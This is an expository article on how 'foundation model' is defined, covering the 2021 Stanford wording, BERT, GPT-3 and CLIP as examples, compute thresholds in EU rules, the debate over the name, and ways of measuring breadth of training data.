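# The definition of "foundation model": the 2021 Stanford wording, attempts to formalise it, and its use in science and law

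## Pretrained models, adaptation, and kinds of definition

A foundation model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that its developers train once on broad data and that they or others can then adapt to a wide range of tasks. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced the term in nearly these words in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a Stanford University report. Researchers in fields including brain imaging and particle physics now use the term, and legislators in the United States and Europe have drafted rules that rely on it. No mathematical definition of it is generally accepted. McDermott, Pollet and colleagues (2026) propose one of the latest in *A Theoretical Framework for Understanding and Building "Any-task inference" Capable Foundation Models*. Their definition covers only some of the models called foundation models, and it excludes BERT, the first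 example on the Stanford group's list.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning

A model here is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. To train it, developers run examples through the function, measure how far its outputs are from the right answers, and adjust the parameters to reduce the error. They repeat this many times and keep the final parameters.

BERT, a language model from Google, is a convenient running example because its training has two separate stages. The first is pretraining, the general training that comes before any particular use. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) took about 3.3 billion words of plain text from books and the English Wikipedia and cut the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They then picked 15% of the tokens at random for the model to predict from the words on either side. If "hairy" was picked in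 the sentence "my dog is hairy", they replaced it with a blank marker 80% of the time, replaced it with a random word such as "apple" 10% of the time, and left it unchanged the remaining 10%. They used this mixture because the blank marker never appears in later use, and a model trained only on marked blanks would be poorly prepared for ordinary text. At the same time, they trained the model to predict whether one passage really followed another in the source.

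Neither exercise required human labelling, because the text already contains the hidden word and the true order of the passages. Training in which the answers come from the data itself is called self-supervision. Pretraining is then no longer limited by the cost of paying people to annotate every example.

Guessing hidden words is of little use in itself, so in a second stage, called fine-tuning, developers train the pretrained model further on labelled examples of one particular job. A job that the model is used for after pretraining is called a downstream task. Devlin and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on eleven such tasks.

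One task was to classify sentiment, with a training set of 67,000 sentences from film reviews that human annotators had marked as positive or negative. BERT converts every token into a vector, which has 768 numbers in the smaller of its two versions. A special marker at the start of the input also gets a vector, which serves as a summary of the whole input. The researchers added one new layer, a grid of 2 × 768 weights that turns this summary into two scores, one for each label. This added 1,536 parameters to the existing 110 million. They then trained all the parameters together, old and new, and the smaller BERT reached 93.5% accuracy.

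The other was question answering, on a set of about 100,000 questions, each paired with a Wikipedia passage that contains the answer. Here the model has to mark where in the passage the answer begins and ends. The only new parts are two vectors, $S$ for the start and $E$ for the end. If $T_i$ is BERT's vector for token $i$, the probability that the answer starts at that token is

$$P_i = \frac{e^{S \cdot T_i}}{\sum_j e^{S \cdot T_j}}$$

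and the same formula with $E$ gives the end. The model returns the span from $i$ to $j$ with the highest value of $S \cdot T_i + E \cdot T_j$, provided that $j$ does not come before $i$.

Pretraining the smaller BERT took four days on four Cloud TPUs, Google's machines for neural-network arithmetic. Each of the fine-tuning runs takes at most an hour on one. Most of the economic case for working this way is that the long computation happens only once and each new task needs only a short one. But fine-tuning also produces a separate altered copy of BERT for each task, and the copy that sorts film reviews does not answer questions, so only the pretrained model is general.

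Adaptation is any step that fits a pretrained model to a particular task, and fine-tuning is one form of it. Devlin and colleagues also kept BERT's parameters fixed and trained a small separate network on the vectors it produced. On a test of identifying names in text, this method scored 96.1, compared with 96.4 for full fine-tuning.

### Prompting, GPT-3 and CLIP

OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was pretrained to predict the next token across 300 billion tokens of text. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) adapted it without further training. They wrote a description of the task into the model's input, sometimes with worked examples, and let the model continue the text. This is called prompting, and the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) also calls it in-context learning. The setting is zero-shot when the prompt has no examples,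 one-shot when it has one, and few-shot when it has several (usually 10 to 100). On a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3%, 68.0% and 71.2% in the three settings, with the same parameters in each.

CLIP, also from OpenAI, works on images. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it to match 400 million pictures from the internet with the text that accompanied them. It can then sort pictures into categories that a user supplies only by name. It converts the picture and each candidate caption ("a photo of a dog") into vectors and picks the caption whose vector is closest to the picture's. On ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, this gave 76.2% accuracy without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training images. It is unclear whether CLIP counts as self-supervised, since people wrote the captions,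 though not for this purpose. Radford and colleagues note that four earlier papers had described similar methods as unsupervised, self-supervised, weakly supervised and supervised respectively.

Bommasani and colleagues name BERT, GPT-3 and CLIP as examples when they define "foundation model", and these three have remained the standard examples. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026), a healthcare study, still introduces the subject with all three. They are therefore good test cases for other definitions, and anyone who proposes a definition that excludes one of them should explain why.

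### Training compute

Several definitions, legal ones above all, lean on the amount of calculation that went into a model. The measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For language models of the transformer type, the design behind both BERT and GPT-3, there is a simple estimate, which goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). When a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass costs 2 operations per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter, costs about twice as much, another 4. With $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens, repeats included, the total is

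$$C \approx 6ND$$

For GPT-3 this gives 6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion, or $3.14 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. Brown and colleagues give a figure of $5.33 \times 10^{20}$ for the larger version of BERT, nearly 600 times less. Regulators use the same formula. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports a European Commission example in which a model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, requires $7.5 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, which matches the formula.

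The estimate is approximate. It omits the computation that compares tokens with one another, which Brown and colleagues put at usually under 10% of the total for the models they examined. Researchers also count $N$ differently. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* left out the table that assigns each token its first vector, while the later "Chinchilla" study included it, as *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains. In the smaller BERT, that table has about 30,000 × 768 entries, a fifth of all the parameters. The token count can also be uncertain. Brown and colleagues assumed 250 billion tokens for BERT, but the batch size and number of steps that Devlin and colleagues report imply about 128 billion, which would halve the estimate. An error of a factor of two hardly matters when comparing BERT with GPT-3, but it could determine whether a model close to a legal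 threshold falls above or below it.

The rule as it stands does not cover CLIP, because CLIP joins an image network to a text network and the two process different amounts of data. Radford and colleagues instead report that the largest transformer version took 12 days to train on 256 graphics processors.

### Four kinds of definition

People who ask for "the definition" of a foundation model may want different things. The Stanford wording is a conceptual definition, which conveys an idea in ordinary words without fixing how to decide every case. It picks out BERT and its relatives well enough, but it has no clear boundary because nobody has said how many tasks make a "wide range". Wording of this kind also changes as others restate it. *Brain Imaging Foundation Models, Are We There Yet?* (2025) lists self-supervised or unsupervised training among the criteria, whereas Bommasani and colleagues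 wrote only that such models generally use self-supervision. Stanford HAI's own glossary entry, *What are Foundation Models?*, adds "typically billions of parameters", although the larger BERT has 340 million.

An operational definition states a test. *Foundation models for high-energy physics* (2025), a review of the use of such models in particle physics, requires among other things that a model do better on a downstream task with pretraining than without it. Anyone with BERT and the film reviews can check this by fine-tuning BERT, training an identical network from scratch on the same sentences, and comparing the results. The test makes the definition clearer, but the result depends on both the model and the task, and it may change with the number of labelled sentences, so somebody still has to choose the tasks and the amount of data.

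A formal definition states conditions in mathematical terms, and every object either satisfies them or does not. McDermott and colleagues offer such a definition for models that can take on any task in a stated set without further training.

A legal definition can take any of the other forms, but legal duties follow from it. The European Union's AI Act describes a "general-purpose AI model" in words, and the Commission's guidelines add a measurable proxy. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* summarises this proxy as more than $10^{23}$ FLOP of training compute plus the ability to generate certain kinds of output, such as text or images. By the estimates above, GPT-3 exceeds the compute threshold and BERT falls short by a factor of almost 200. BERT is therefore a foundation model by the Stanford wording, but it is outside the class that McDermott and colleagues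 chose to define and well below the European threshold. These definitions serve different purposes and don't contradict each other, but a claim that a model "is a foundation model" establishes little unless the definition is given.

### A formal definition that succeeded

Words that look as loose as "adaptable" can be defined mathematically. "Learnable", for example, has had an accepted formal definition for decades. That definition, PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnability, came out of *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984), which aimed to study learning with a precise method.

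The setting is a set $X$ of possible inputs and a class $\mathcal{C}$ of rules, each of which answers yes or no for every input. One rule $c$ from the class is the true one. The learner does not know which, and sees only examples with their correct answers. In the form that *PAC Learning, VC Dimension, and the Arithmetic Hierarchy* (2014) gives, $\mathcal{C}$ is PAC learnable if and only if there is an algorithm such that, for every rule $c$ in $\mathcal{C}$, every $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ between 0 and ½, and every probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$ on $X$, the following holds. Given $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, the algorithm takes some number $n$ of examples drawn independently from $\mathcal{D}$ and, with probability at least $1-\delta$, returns a rule $h$ for which

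$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}[h(x) \neq c(x)] \leq \epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the error the learner may make ("approximately") and $\delta$ is the chance that the whole procedure fails ("probably").

For example, the inputs might be temperature readings, and the class might contain every rule of the form "yes if the reading is at least $t$". The algorithm uses the lowest reading labelled yes as its threshold, or answers no to everything if it saw no yes. It can be wrong only on readings between the true $t$ and its own threshold. Its error exceeds $\epsilon$ only if all $n$ examples missed a range just above $t$ that has probability at least $\epsilon$, and the chance of this is at most $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 0.05, 59 examples are enough, because $0.95^{59}$ is about 0.048. That number holds for every threshold and every distribution of readings, so the class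 is learnable. The class of all possible yes-or-no rules on the readings is not learnable. *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) explains that with such unrestricted classes, the learner fails on some distribution however much data it has.

The order of the quantifiers ("there is", "for every") matters. The algorithm comes first, so the same algorithm must work for every rule. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, instead puts the algorithm after the rule and the distribution. Read literally, that would make every class learnable, since for each rule there is a trivial algorithm that ignores the data and returns that rule. The slip does little harm, because any reader can find it by checking the standard statement.

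An accepted definition also lets people prove theorems about the concept it defines. The VC dimension of a class is the size of the largest set of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. The temperature rules have VC dimension 1, because no rule labels the lower of two readings "yes" and the higher "no". Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth proved that, under mild technical conditions, a class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. Definitions of PAC learnability do vary. Valiant required learning to take a polynomial number of steps, and some textbook versions keep a limit on computation while others drop it. But each version is exact, so people who disagree over which to use can write down the condition they disagree about.

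Putting "can be adapted to a wide range of downstream tasks" into this form would require naming the tasks, saying whether the model must succeed on all or only most of them, setting a level of success, and limiting the data, computation and labour allowed for adaptation. The Stanford wording specifies none of these, and the limits on adaptation can greatly affect whether a model qualifies. BERT classifies film reviews well after fine-tuning all its parameters on 67,000 labelled sentences. Whether it could do so without further training is much less clear. McDermott and colleagues note that models trained to predict hidden words could in theory work that way, but that researchers have explored this less.

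## The 2021 Stanford definition and its name

Rishi Bommasani and more than a hundred co-authors published their report of over 200 pages in August 2021. They define a foundation model in one sentence of the introduction. In their wording, it is "any model that is trained on broad data", with a note in parentheses that this is "generally using self-supervision at scale", and it "can be adapted", for example by fine-tuning, to "a wide range of downstream tasks". The definition requires broad training data and adaptability to many tasks. Self-supervision at scale is typical but not required.

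### The wording, part by part

"Any model" sets no limit on the type of model. The definition does not mention neural networks, transformers or parameter counts. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* does state that foundation models rest on deep neural networks, but as a remark about current technology. The data do not have to be text either. *Reflections on Foundation Models* (2021), Bommasani and Percy Liang's reply to critics, published by Stanford HAI, lists foundation models for images, computer code, proteins, speech and molecules.

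The definition requires "broad data" but gives no measure of breadth. The word "generally" makes self-supervision optional, so CLIP can count as a foundation model whether or not training on captions is self-supervised.

The report's abstract and introduction define slightly different classes of model because they place "at scale" differently. The abstract keeps an older wording, in which Bommasani and colleagues describe a model "trained on broad data at scale", so scale is a condition. In the introduction's newer wording, the phrase sits inside the parenthesis, after "generally", which makes scale a typical feature, like self-supervision. A small model that learned from varied data and adapts to many tasks therefore meets the introduction's definition but not the abstract's. Neither version gives a figure for scale, so the difference is hard to act on, but only the older wording supports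 adding a size threshold.

Because the definition says "can be adapted", a model can qualify before anyone has adapted it. Fine-tuning is only an example, so prompting counts too. The adaptation must come after the general training, however. In a footnote, Bommasani and colleagues discuss a 2008 network that Collobert and Weston trained on downstream tasks and, at the same time, on a task similar to BERT's hidden-word exercise. They call the work prescient but distinguish it from foundation models because it did not produce a single model that people could adapt afterwards. The definition doesn't specify how wide the range of tasks must be or how well the adapted model must perform them.

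The same group has worded the definition differently elsewhere, and the differences concern these same points. The invitation to the first workshop of Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which Liang directs, describes a model "trained on raw data" that can be "usefully adapted" (Stanford CRFM, 2021). Taken strictly, "raw" would exclude a model trained on annotated examples, and "usefully" adds an unspecified standard of success. In an interview for Stanford's *Podcast episode* (2022), Bommasani spoke of data that are broad "for some sense of 'broad'" and of models that are "intended or that are used for a wide range of downstream applications". What a model is intended for, what it is used for and what it can do may differ. A developer may intend a model for many tasks that it turns out to do badly, and a hospital may use a model for one task when it could do fifty. These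 versions are probably loose paraphrases rather than changes of mind, but a borderline model could meet one and not another.

Other writers have turned the typical features into something close to criteria. In *Foundation models in brief*, Schneider (2022) quotes the definition in full and then tabulates the differences from earlier deep learning. The table describes a foundation model as a very large transformer that responds to prompts and learns by self-supervision from unlabelled data. This description fits GPT-3 reasonably well, but it fits BERT less well because BERT's developers adapted it by fine-tuning. The entry on labels is also hard to reconcile with Schneider's own remark that CLIP learned from annotated images.

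### Emergence and homogenization

Bommasani and colleagues summarise the significance of foundation models in two words, emergence and homogenization. Emergence means that a system's behaviour is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". Homogenization is the "consolidation of methodologies for building machine learning systems" across many applications. They trace both through three stages of AI research:

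| Stage | What emerges from training | What becomes the same across applications |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning, from the 1990s | How to perform the task | The learning algorithm, such as logistic regression |
| Deep learning, from about 2010 | The high-level features used for prediction | The architecture, such as the convolutional network |
| Foundation models, from the end of 2018 | Whole functions, such as in-context learning | The model itself, such as GPT-3 |

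"On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" uses the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 as its main example of emergence. GPT-3 has more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2 and could take on a task from a prompt alone, although nobody had specifically trained it to do so or expected that it would. The paper illustrates homogenization with language research, where almost all the best systems of 2021 were adaptations of a few models such as BERT. An improvement to one of those models could benefit the whole field at once, but every system built on it could also inherit its biases. The paper describes the combination as risky because emergence makes a model's flaws hard to foresee and homogenization spreads them.

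None of this is required for a model to count as a foundation model. It could hardly be, because, as the table shows, both trends were under way decades before BERT and so separate foundation models from earlier systems only by degree. Homogenization also describes a field rather than any one model, so a model that meets the definition but that nobody downloads makes nothing more uniform. If widespread reuse were a requirement, a model could enter or leave the class without any change to its parameters, because other people started or stopped using it.

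Critics who accepted the class still objected to the two terms. In *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, Steinhardt (2021) argues that the Stanford description of emergence better fits a self-organizing system, the kind that tends to produce emergent behaviour. Steinhardt reserves "emergence" for a qualitative change that results from a change in quantity, such as ice melting as the temperature rises. The machine learning example is arithmetic, which appeared in GPT-3 with a 30-fold increase in model size. A skill that nobody programmed and that grows smoothly with scale is therefore emergent in the Stanford sense but not in Steinhardt's.

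Blodgett and Madaio (2021) point out in *Risks of AI Foundation Models in Education* that the report uses "homogenization" in its opening chapter for models and methods becoming alike, and in its chapter on society for outcomes becoming alike. Their worry is about outcomes. The report's education section proposes training teaching models on recorded lectures from online courses. Blodgett and Madaio expect this to favour teaching by lecture, which research on learning suggests is less effective than active learning. This could happen without a shared model, since ten separate models trained on the same recordings might all favour lectures.

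### The sociological element

The definition alone does not explain why Bommasani and colleagues date the era of foundation models from the end of 2018, around the arrival of BERT. Word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector, were already a product of self-supervised learning, and Bommasani and colleagues write that these embeddings "provided the basis for a wide range of NLP models" (NLP is natural language processing). They also write that earlier work in computer vision had shown that models pretrained on large annotated datasets "can transfer to numerous downstream settings". The vision models could reasonably be excluded because their data were too narrow, and word embeddings because researchers used them as an ingredient of other models instead of adapting them, but the definition in the introduction includes neither criterion.

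*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* bases its account partly on a change among researchers, a "sociological inflection point" around BERT. According to the paper, self-supervised learning with language models was one subarea of language research among several before 2019. Afterwards the rest of the field built on it, and the paper attributes the start of the new era to the "acceptance that a single model could be useful" for so many tasks. In the interview for Stanford, Bommasani called the definition "maybe a reasonable technical characterization", but said that a conceptual shift in how people think about AI, or a sociological shift in how they do the work, might characterise these models equally well or better.

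This is a large concession for anyone who wants a sharper definition, because researchers' habits cannot be found by inspecting a model's parameters, data or test scores. An exact copy of BERT trained in 2015 and left unused on a disk would meet the written definition as well as BERT does, but it would not have changed how anyone worked. The fairest reading is probably that the sociological shift explains why the class deserved a name, while the written conditions decide what belongs to it, since the report describes the shift in its history of the field and not in its definition. On that reading, the written conditions include more of the older models than the history does.

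### Choosing the name

Bommasani and colleagues also wanted the name to mark a change in practice. They write that "pretrained model" and "self-supervised model" captured part of the technical side but would not convey the significance of the shift to people outside machine learning. Stanford HAI adds that "self-supervised" ties the class to one kind of training objective, and that "pretrained" suggests everything noteworthy happens after pretraining. "Language model" was too narrow because it leaves out models of images, proteins and much else.

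"General-purpose model" and "multi-purpose model" came closer because they convey the many uses. The authors rejected both because they hide the model's unfinished state and its need for adaptation. (The European Union later chose "general-purpose" for its own legal category.) "Task-agnostic model" described how the model was trained but not what that meant for the applications people would build. The center's longer list included "base model", "platform model", "pluripotent model" and "universal model". After several weeks of debate, its members compared the candidates in a tournament and settled on "foundation model". According to Stanford HAI, the name is still not everyone's favourite there.

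The word "foundation" was meant to convey three things. The model is "itself incomplete but serves as the common basis" for many task-specific models. Its quality is very important, because a bad foundation endangers whatever is built on it. And the quality of existing models was unknown, because "we cannot characterize whether the foundation is trustworthy or not". Stanford HAI also defends choosing "foundation" over "foundational", on the grounds that a foundation can be shaky, whereas "foundational" would have implied that the models supply fundamental principles.

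The name "foundation model" implies that people must adapt the model, but the definition requires only that they can. Bommasani and colleagues write elsewhere in the report that foundation models are "unfinished and generally should not be used directly". A model that did many tasks well as released, and that developers could also fine-tune for others, would meet the definition, but it would be odd to call it "unfinished". Counting every prompt as adaptation would remove the mismatch, but then no language model that takes instructions would ever be used directly, and the warning against direct use would be unnecessary.

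### The dispute over the name

The name drew criticism at once. At the center's workshop in late August 2021, Jitendra Malik, a computer vision researcher at Berkeley, told the audience: "These models are castles in the air. They have no foundations whatsoever." Malik's written statement, *Response on "Foundation Models"* (2021), is milder. Malik likes the core idea of training large generic models and then fine-tuning them, and points out that the Berkeley group did something similar in 2014, when it pretrained a network on ImageNet and fine-tuned it to detect objects. Malik objects to the name because it suggests that language models could be the basis of AI research in general, as logic and expert systems were once supposed to be, but allows that the report may have been meant to make a weaker claim. Malik holds that intelligence grows out of perceiving and acting in a physical world,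 and that language models lack this grounding, though they are still "quite useful castles".

Marcus and Davis (2021), in *Has AI found a new Foundation?*, an essay in the online magazine *The Gradient*, started from the ordinary meaning of "foundation". Programmers can write a word processor because the operating system beneath it stores and retrieves files with almost perfect reliability. They argued that a foundation for AI should similarly be able to absorb new information, use it reliably, and reason dependably from one point to another. They listed seven things such a foundation would need, including a running model of the world, common sense and a capacity to reason about human values.

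The models of 2021 fell well short of this. BERT completed "A robin is a" with "bird", and gave the same answer for "A robin is not a". When Marcus and Davis gave GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person who adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, GPT-3 wrote that the person drinks it and is now dead. Marcus and Davis concluded that the new label was misleading, and questioned why the Stanford authors would call something a foundation while admitting that they did not understand its quality.

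Models have improved greatly since then, and developers now routinely connect them to calculators and databases, which Marcus and Davis thought they had "no natural way" to use, so the examples have lost most of their force. The question about the word is still fair. Stanford HAI's answer is that "foundation" names a function. A house rests on its foundation whether or not the foundation is sound, and the existing models were "shaky foundations in significant ways". The reply also states that foundation models are only one component of an AI system, not the foundations of AI, so Stanford does not make the claim that Malik attacked. The reply answers Marcus and Davis less well, because the Stanford researchers had chosen the word partly for its associations with stability, safety and "reliable bedrock". They hoped the models would have these qualities, but a reader could reasonably take the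 word to mean that the models already had them.

Meredith Whittaker, then faculty director of the AI Now Institute, objected to the name on political grounds. In Emerging Tech Brew's *At Stanford's “foundation models” workshop, large language model debate resurfaces* (2021), Whittaker said, "They renamed something that already had a name; they're called large language models". In December 2020, Google had fired Timnit Gebru, the co-leader of its AI ethics team, after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of such models. Whittaker argued that people who searched for the new term would not find that history, and called the renaming an attempt at erasure.

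Stanford HAI replied that foundation models are a "strict superset" of large language models, so the old name would have been wrong for the wider class. This is right, as CLIP shows, although "strict superset" is accurate only if every large language model learned from data broad enough to qualify. Emerging Tech Brew confused the two classes and had to correct an article that had implied that all foundation models are language models. Stanford HAI conceded that the new term might obscure earlier criticism and said that people who use it should bring up the history. It also argued that the name gives the criticism more weight, because a flaw in something that thousands of applications rely on matters more than a flaw in a standalone product. It did not address Whittaker's point about what people would find in a search engine.

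Some critics used the name to criticise the research programme behind it. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech called the name a brilliant "PR stunt" that presented the models as an inevitable part of AI's future, and the linguist Emily Bender feared that exaggerated claims would crowd out other research. Marcus and Davis quote both with approval and complain that the report ignores most of what researchers learned in earlier decades about machine learning, language and the mind. Stanford HAI answered that the current trajectory was not inevitable and that many of the center's members worked on other approaches, including some at odds with foundation models. Someone could agree with all of these criticisms without disputing which models the definition covers.

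The definition itself attracted very little criticism. Marcus and Davis describe the approach much as the report does and object that it is not new, which its authors also admit. Blodgett and Madaio note that the name is contested, but use it throughout for the same class of models. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich had tweeted that these were "foundations of sand". In a discussion that AIhub (2021) published that October, he said that most of the controversy on Twitter had been about the term, and he thought the authors gave "a pretty good rationale" for it.

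Two remarks from that autumn bear on the definition, although neither was presented as a comment on it. Marcus and Davis granted that large pretrained models can do almost anything well enough for a demonstration, but "there is precious little that they can do reliably". The Stanford definition leaves open whether "can be adapted" means adapted to work reliably or only well enough for a demonstration. Almost no model would have qualified in 2021 on the first reading, while many already did on the second. In the AIhub discussion, Stephen Hanson of Rutgers compared GPT-3 to a Rorschach test, because people see an impressive output and read ability into it, and asked "how is that a test of its general abilities to solve problems?"

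## Broad data as a criterion

"Broad data" in the Stanford definition could mean a large volume of data, many sources or subjects, an even mixture of them, or coverage of a wide range of useful tasks.

### Volume and counts

Volume is the easiest of these to check. *Foundation models for high-energy physics* in effect uses volume as its criterion, since it replaces "broad data" with "a large amount of data". But a large corpus may have little variety. A developer can double a corpus's volume by copying it, and an archive of weather maps can take up more disk space than all of Wikipedia. Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, reviewed 135 image and text datasets whose creators presented them as more diverse. They found no agreed meaning of "diverse" and warn that curators often confuse size with diversity.

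A count of sources or subjects comes closer to the ordinary meaning of "broad". *Brain Imaging Foundation Models, Are We There Yet?* uses a rule under which a brain imaging model qualifies if its training data include at least two imaging methods (such as MRI and CT), two organs including the brain, or two brain diseases. The rule is easy to apply, but it ignores proportions, so a model trained on a million MRI scans and a single CT scan would pass.

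The number of sources also depends on what counts as one. BERT's corpus had two, books and Wikipedia. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Organize the Web* that some recent corpora contain trillions of tokens from only one source, CommonCrawl, a public archive of web pages. BERT's far smaller corpus is therefore broader by number of sources. But if each website counts as a source, a modest sample of CommonCrawl has more than 14 million.

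### Entropy

Entropy takes proportions into account. If a share $p_i$ of the corpus falls into category $i$, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

This is zero when everything falls into one category. With $k$ categories, it has a maximum of $\log_2 k$ when all categories have equal shares.

Take a corpus of 90% web text and 10% code. With those two categories,

$$H = -(0.9 \log_2 0.9 + 0.1 \log_2 0.1) \approx 0.47$$

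Splitting the web text into nine subjects of equal size, such as sport, health and politics, raises the entropy to $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits, because each subject then makes up 10% of the corpus, as code does. The text itself hasn't changed. The extra 2.85 bits are the entropy of the nine-way split, $\log_2 9$, multiplied by 0.9, the share of the corpus that was split. Splitting a category never lowers the entropy, so anyone can get a higher score by using finer categories.

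With real data, too, the measured entropy depends on the categories chosen. Wettig and colleagues sorted 200 billion tokens of CommonCrawl text into 24 topics, and separately into 24 formats such as news article, product page and personal blog. The shares they report give an entropy of about 4.4 bits by topic and 3.9 by format. Topic and format are nearly independent, so classifying every page by both gives about 7.9 bits. With "CommonCrawl" as the only category, the entropy is zero. A standards body could fix one official list of topics, but a list made for web pages would be useless for proteins or brain scans.

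Entropy also doesn't measure how different the categories are from one another. Ten equal collections of recipes, each for a different kind of cake, have the same entropy of 3.32 bits as ten equal collections on ten sciences. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) follows an older scheme that separates variety (how many categories there are), balance (how evenly the items are spread over them) and disparity (how far apart the categories lie). Entropy reflects only variety and balance.

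A measure can include disparity by dropping the categories and comparing items directly. *The Vendi Score* (2022) uses a matrix of the similarities between every pair of items. The score is the exponential of the entropy of the matrix's eigenvalues, and it represents the effective number of distinct items. Two identical documents score 1, two with nothing in common score 2, and two with a similarity of 0.5 score about 1.75. *Beyond Scale* (2023) proposes another such measure for language-model data, the diversity coefficient, which averages pairwise comparisons. The coefficient rose as artificial text drew on more hidden concepts.

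The Vendi Score still requires someone to decide what makes two items similar. A poem and a news report about the same football match, for example, are close in subject but far apart in style. *Is Pre-training Truly Better Than Meta-Learning?* (2023) objects that the score takes this comparison as given and so avoids "arguably the hardest part of the problem". Su and colleagues collected 21 measures of diversity and found that different measures can give the same data very different scores. They tested each measure on series of five datasets that differed only in variety, balance or disparity, and checked whether the scores changed in the right direction. The most commonly used measure, the average distance between pairs of items, did worse than several others.

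A developer choosing between two corpora only needs to rank them correctly by breadth, but a definition also needs a cut-off for what counts as broad. To apply that cut-off, outsiders would also need to know what the data contain. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), which examines what developers disclose about pretraining, includes an indicator for the mix of domains in the data and rules out answers as vague as "internet data".

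### Coverage of useful tasks

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper on highly capable foundation models that could pose severe risks to public safety, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) tried to define breadth by what the data are useful for. They wanted rules that could apply during development, so a regulator would have to know before training whether a planned model was covered. At that stage the developer can describe the data, but nobody can yet test the model's abilities.

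They therefore suggested that training data are broad if they contain "data on many economically or strategically useful tasks". Large collections of ordinary text, such as CommonCrawl, meet this condition, but narrower datasets, such as weather data, do not. They treated the range of downstream uses as a second feature. Large language models clearly have many uses, while a model that only generates music has far fewer, even if it learned from recordings of every genre and period.

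Anderljung and colleagues concluded that the concepts were vague and "may not be appropriate for a regulatory definition". They noted that judges and regulators often rule on vague concepts, but thought a better approach might be possible. They suggested that a regulator could list types of architecture, such as transformer-based language models, or behaviours, such as competently answering questions on many topics, and cover any planned model expected to have them. They did not find this fully satisfying either, and called for more work on a better definition. Both kinds of list would be easier to apply, largely because they leave out the breadth of the data.

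The attempt improves on entropy in that it gives a reason for preferring some categories to others, but it still requires a way to count tasks. *A Foundation Model for the Earth System* (Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2024) lists shipping, coastal defences, aquaculture, offshore energy and disaster preparedness as uses of wave forecasts alone. Weather data therefore serve many economically useful tasks if tasks are counted by industry, but only one, forecasting, if they are counted by type of output. It is also unclear when a corpus contains "data on" a task. The web has many translated sentences, which are examples of translation, but its pages about surgery only describe it.

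### Five hard cases

A classifier trained on labelled ImageNet learned from photographs in 1,000 categories of nearly equal size. The entropy is therefore close to $\log_2 1000$, or 10 bits, more than double the topic score of the web corpus, yet few people would call ImageNet broader than the web. Its data are broad relative to photographs of objects and animals, but narrow relative to everything people do with images, which includes reading X-rays and charts.

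The labels do not disqualify the classifier, because the definition makes self-supervision optional. They may still limit what it learns, since Bommasani and colleagues suggest that predicting parts of the input gives a richer result than training on "a more limited label space". A requirement of scale would probably exclude the classifier, because CLIP learned from about 300 times as many images. Usage is inconsistent. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists self-supervision as a distinguishing feature and describes broad data as often web-scale, yet its canonical vision foundation models include ResNet, which first became known as an ImageNet classifier.

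Word embeddings meet the broad-data criterion more easily, because a developer can train them on the same text as BERT, so their data can be just as broad relative to language. Breadth, scale and self-supervision do not distinguish them from BERT, so anyone who wants to exclude them from the definition has to appeal to what the training produces.

A protein model typically learns by predicting hidden amino acids, much as BERT predicts hidden words. Sequences from many species are broad for protein data but narrow compared with the range of subjects on the web. Neither self-supervision nor scale changes this, because another billion sequences would still describe only one kind of molecule. Such data would meet the data requirement in *Machine Learning* (2025), a review for physicists, which asks only for a comprehensive dataset "within a certain domain" and generality over tasks in that domain.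 *Defining Foundation Models for Computational Science* (2025) calls for a broad range of "scientific application types or physical systems", so a model trained only on proteins would probably not qualify.

Microsoft's weather model Aurora is harder to dismiss as narrow than the remark about weather data suggests. Bodnar and colleagues pretrained it on more than a million hours of forecasts, reconstructions of past weather and climate simulations, which differ in resolution and in the quantities they record. Aurora learned to predict the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead, so the correct answers were already in the data. The researchers then fine-tuned it to forecast air pollution, ocean waves, cyclone tracks and high-resolution weather. For air pollution, the fine-tuned model beat one trained from scratch on every target, by 54% on average. The data are broad relative to the atmosphere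 but narrow relative to the economy as a whole, and adding more hours of weather would not change that narrowness. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) places foundation models on a continuum, from specialised models trained on data from devices to language models trained on human writing. On that view, Aurora and GPT-3 are both foundation models that differ in degree.

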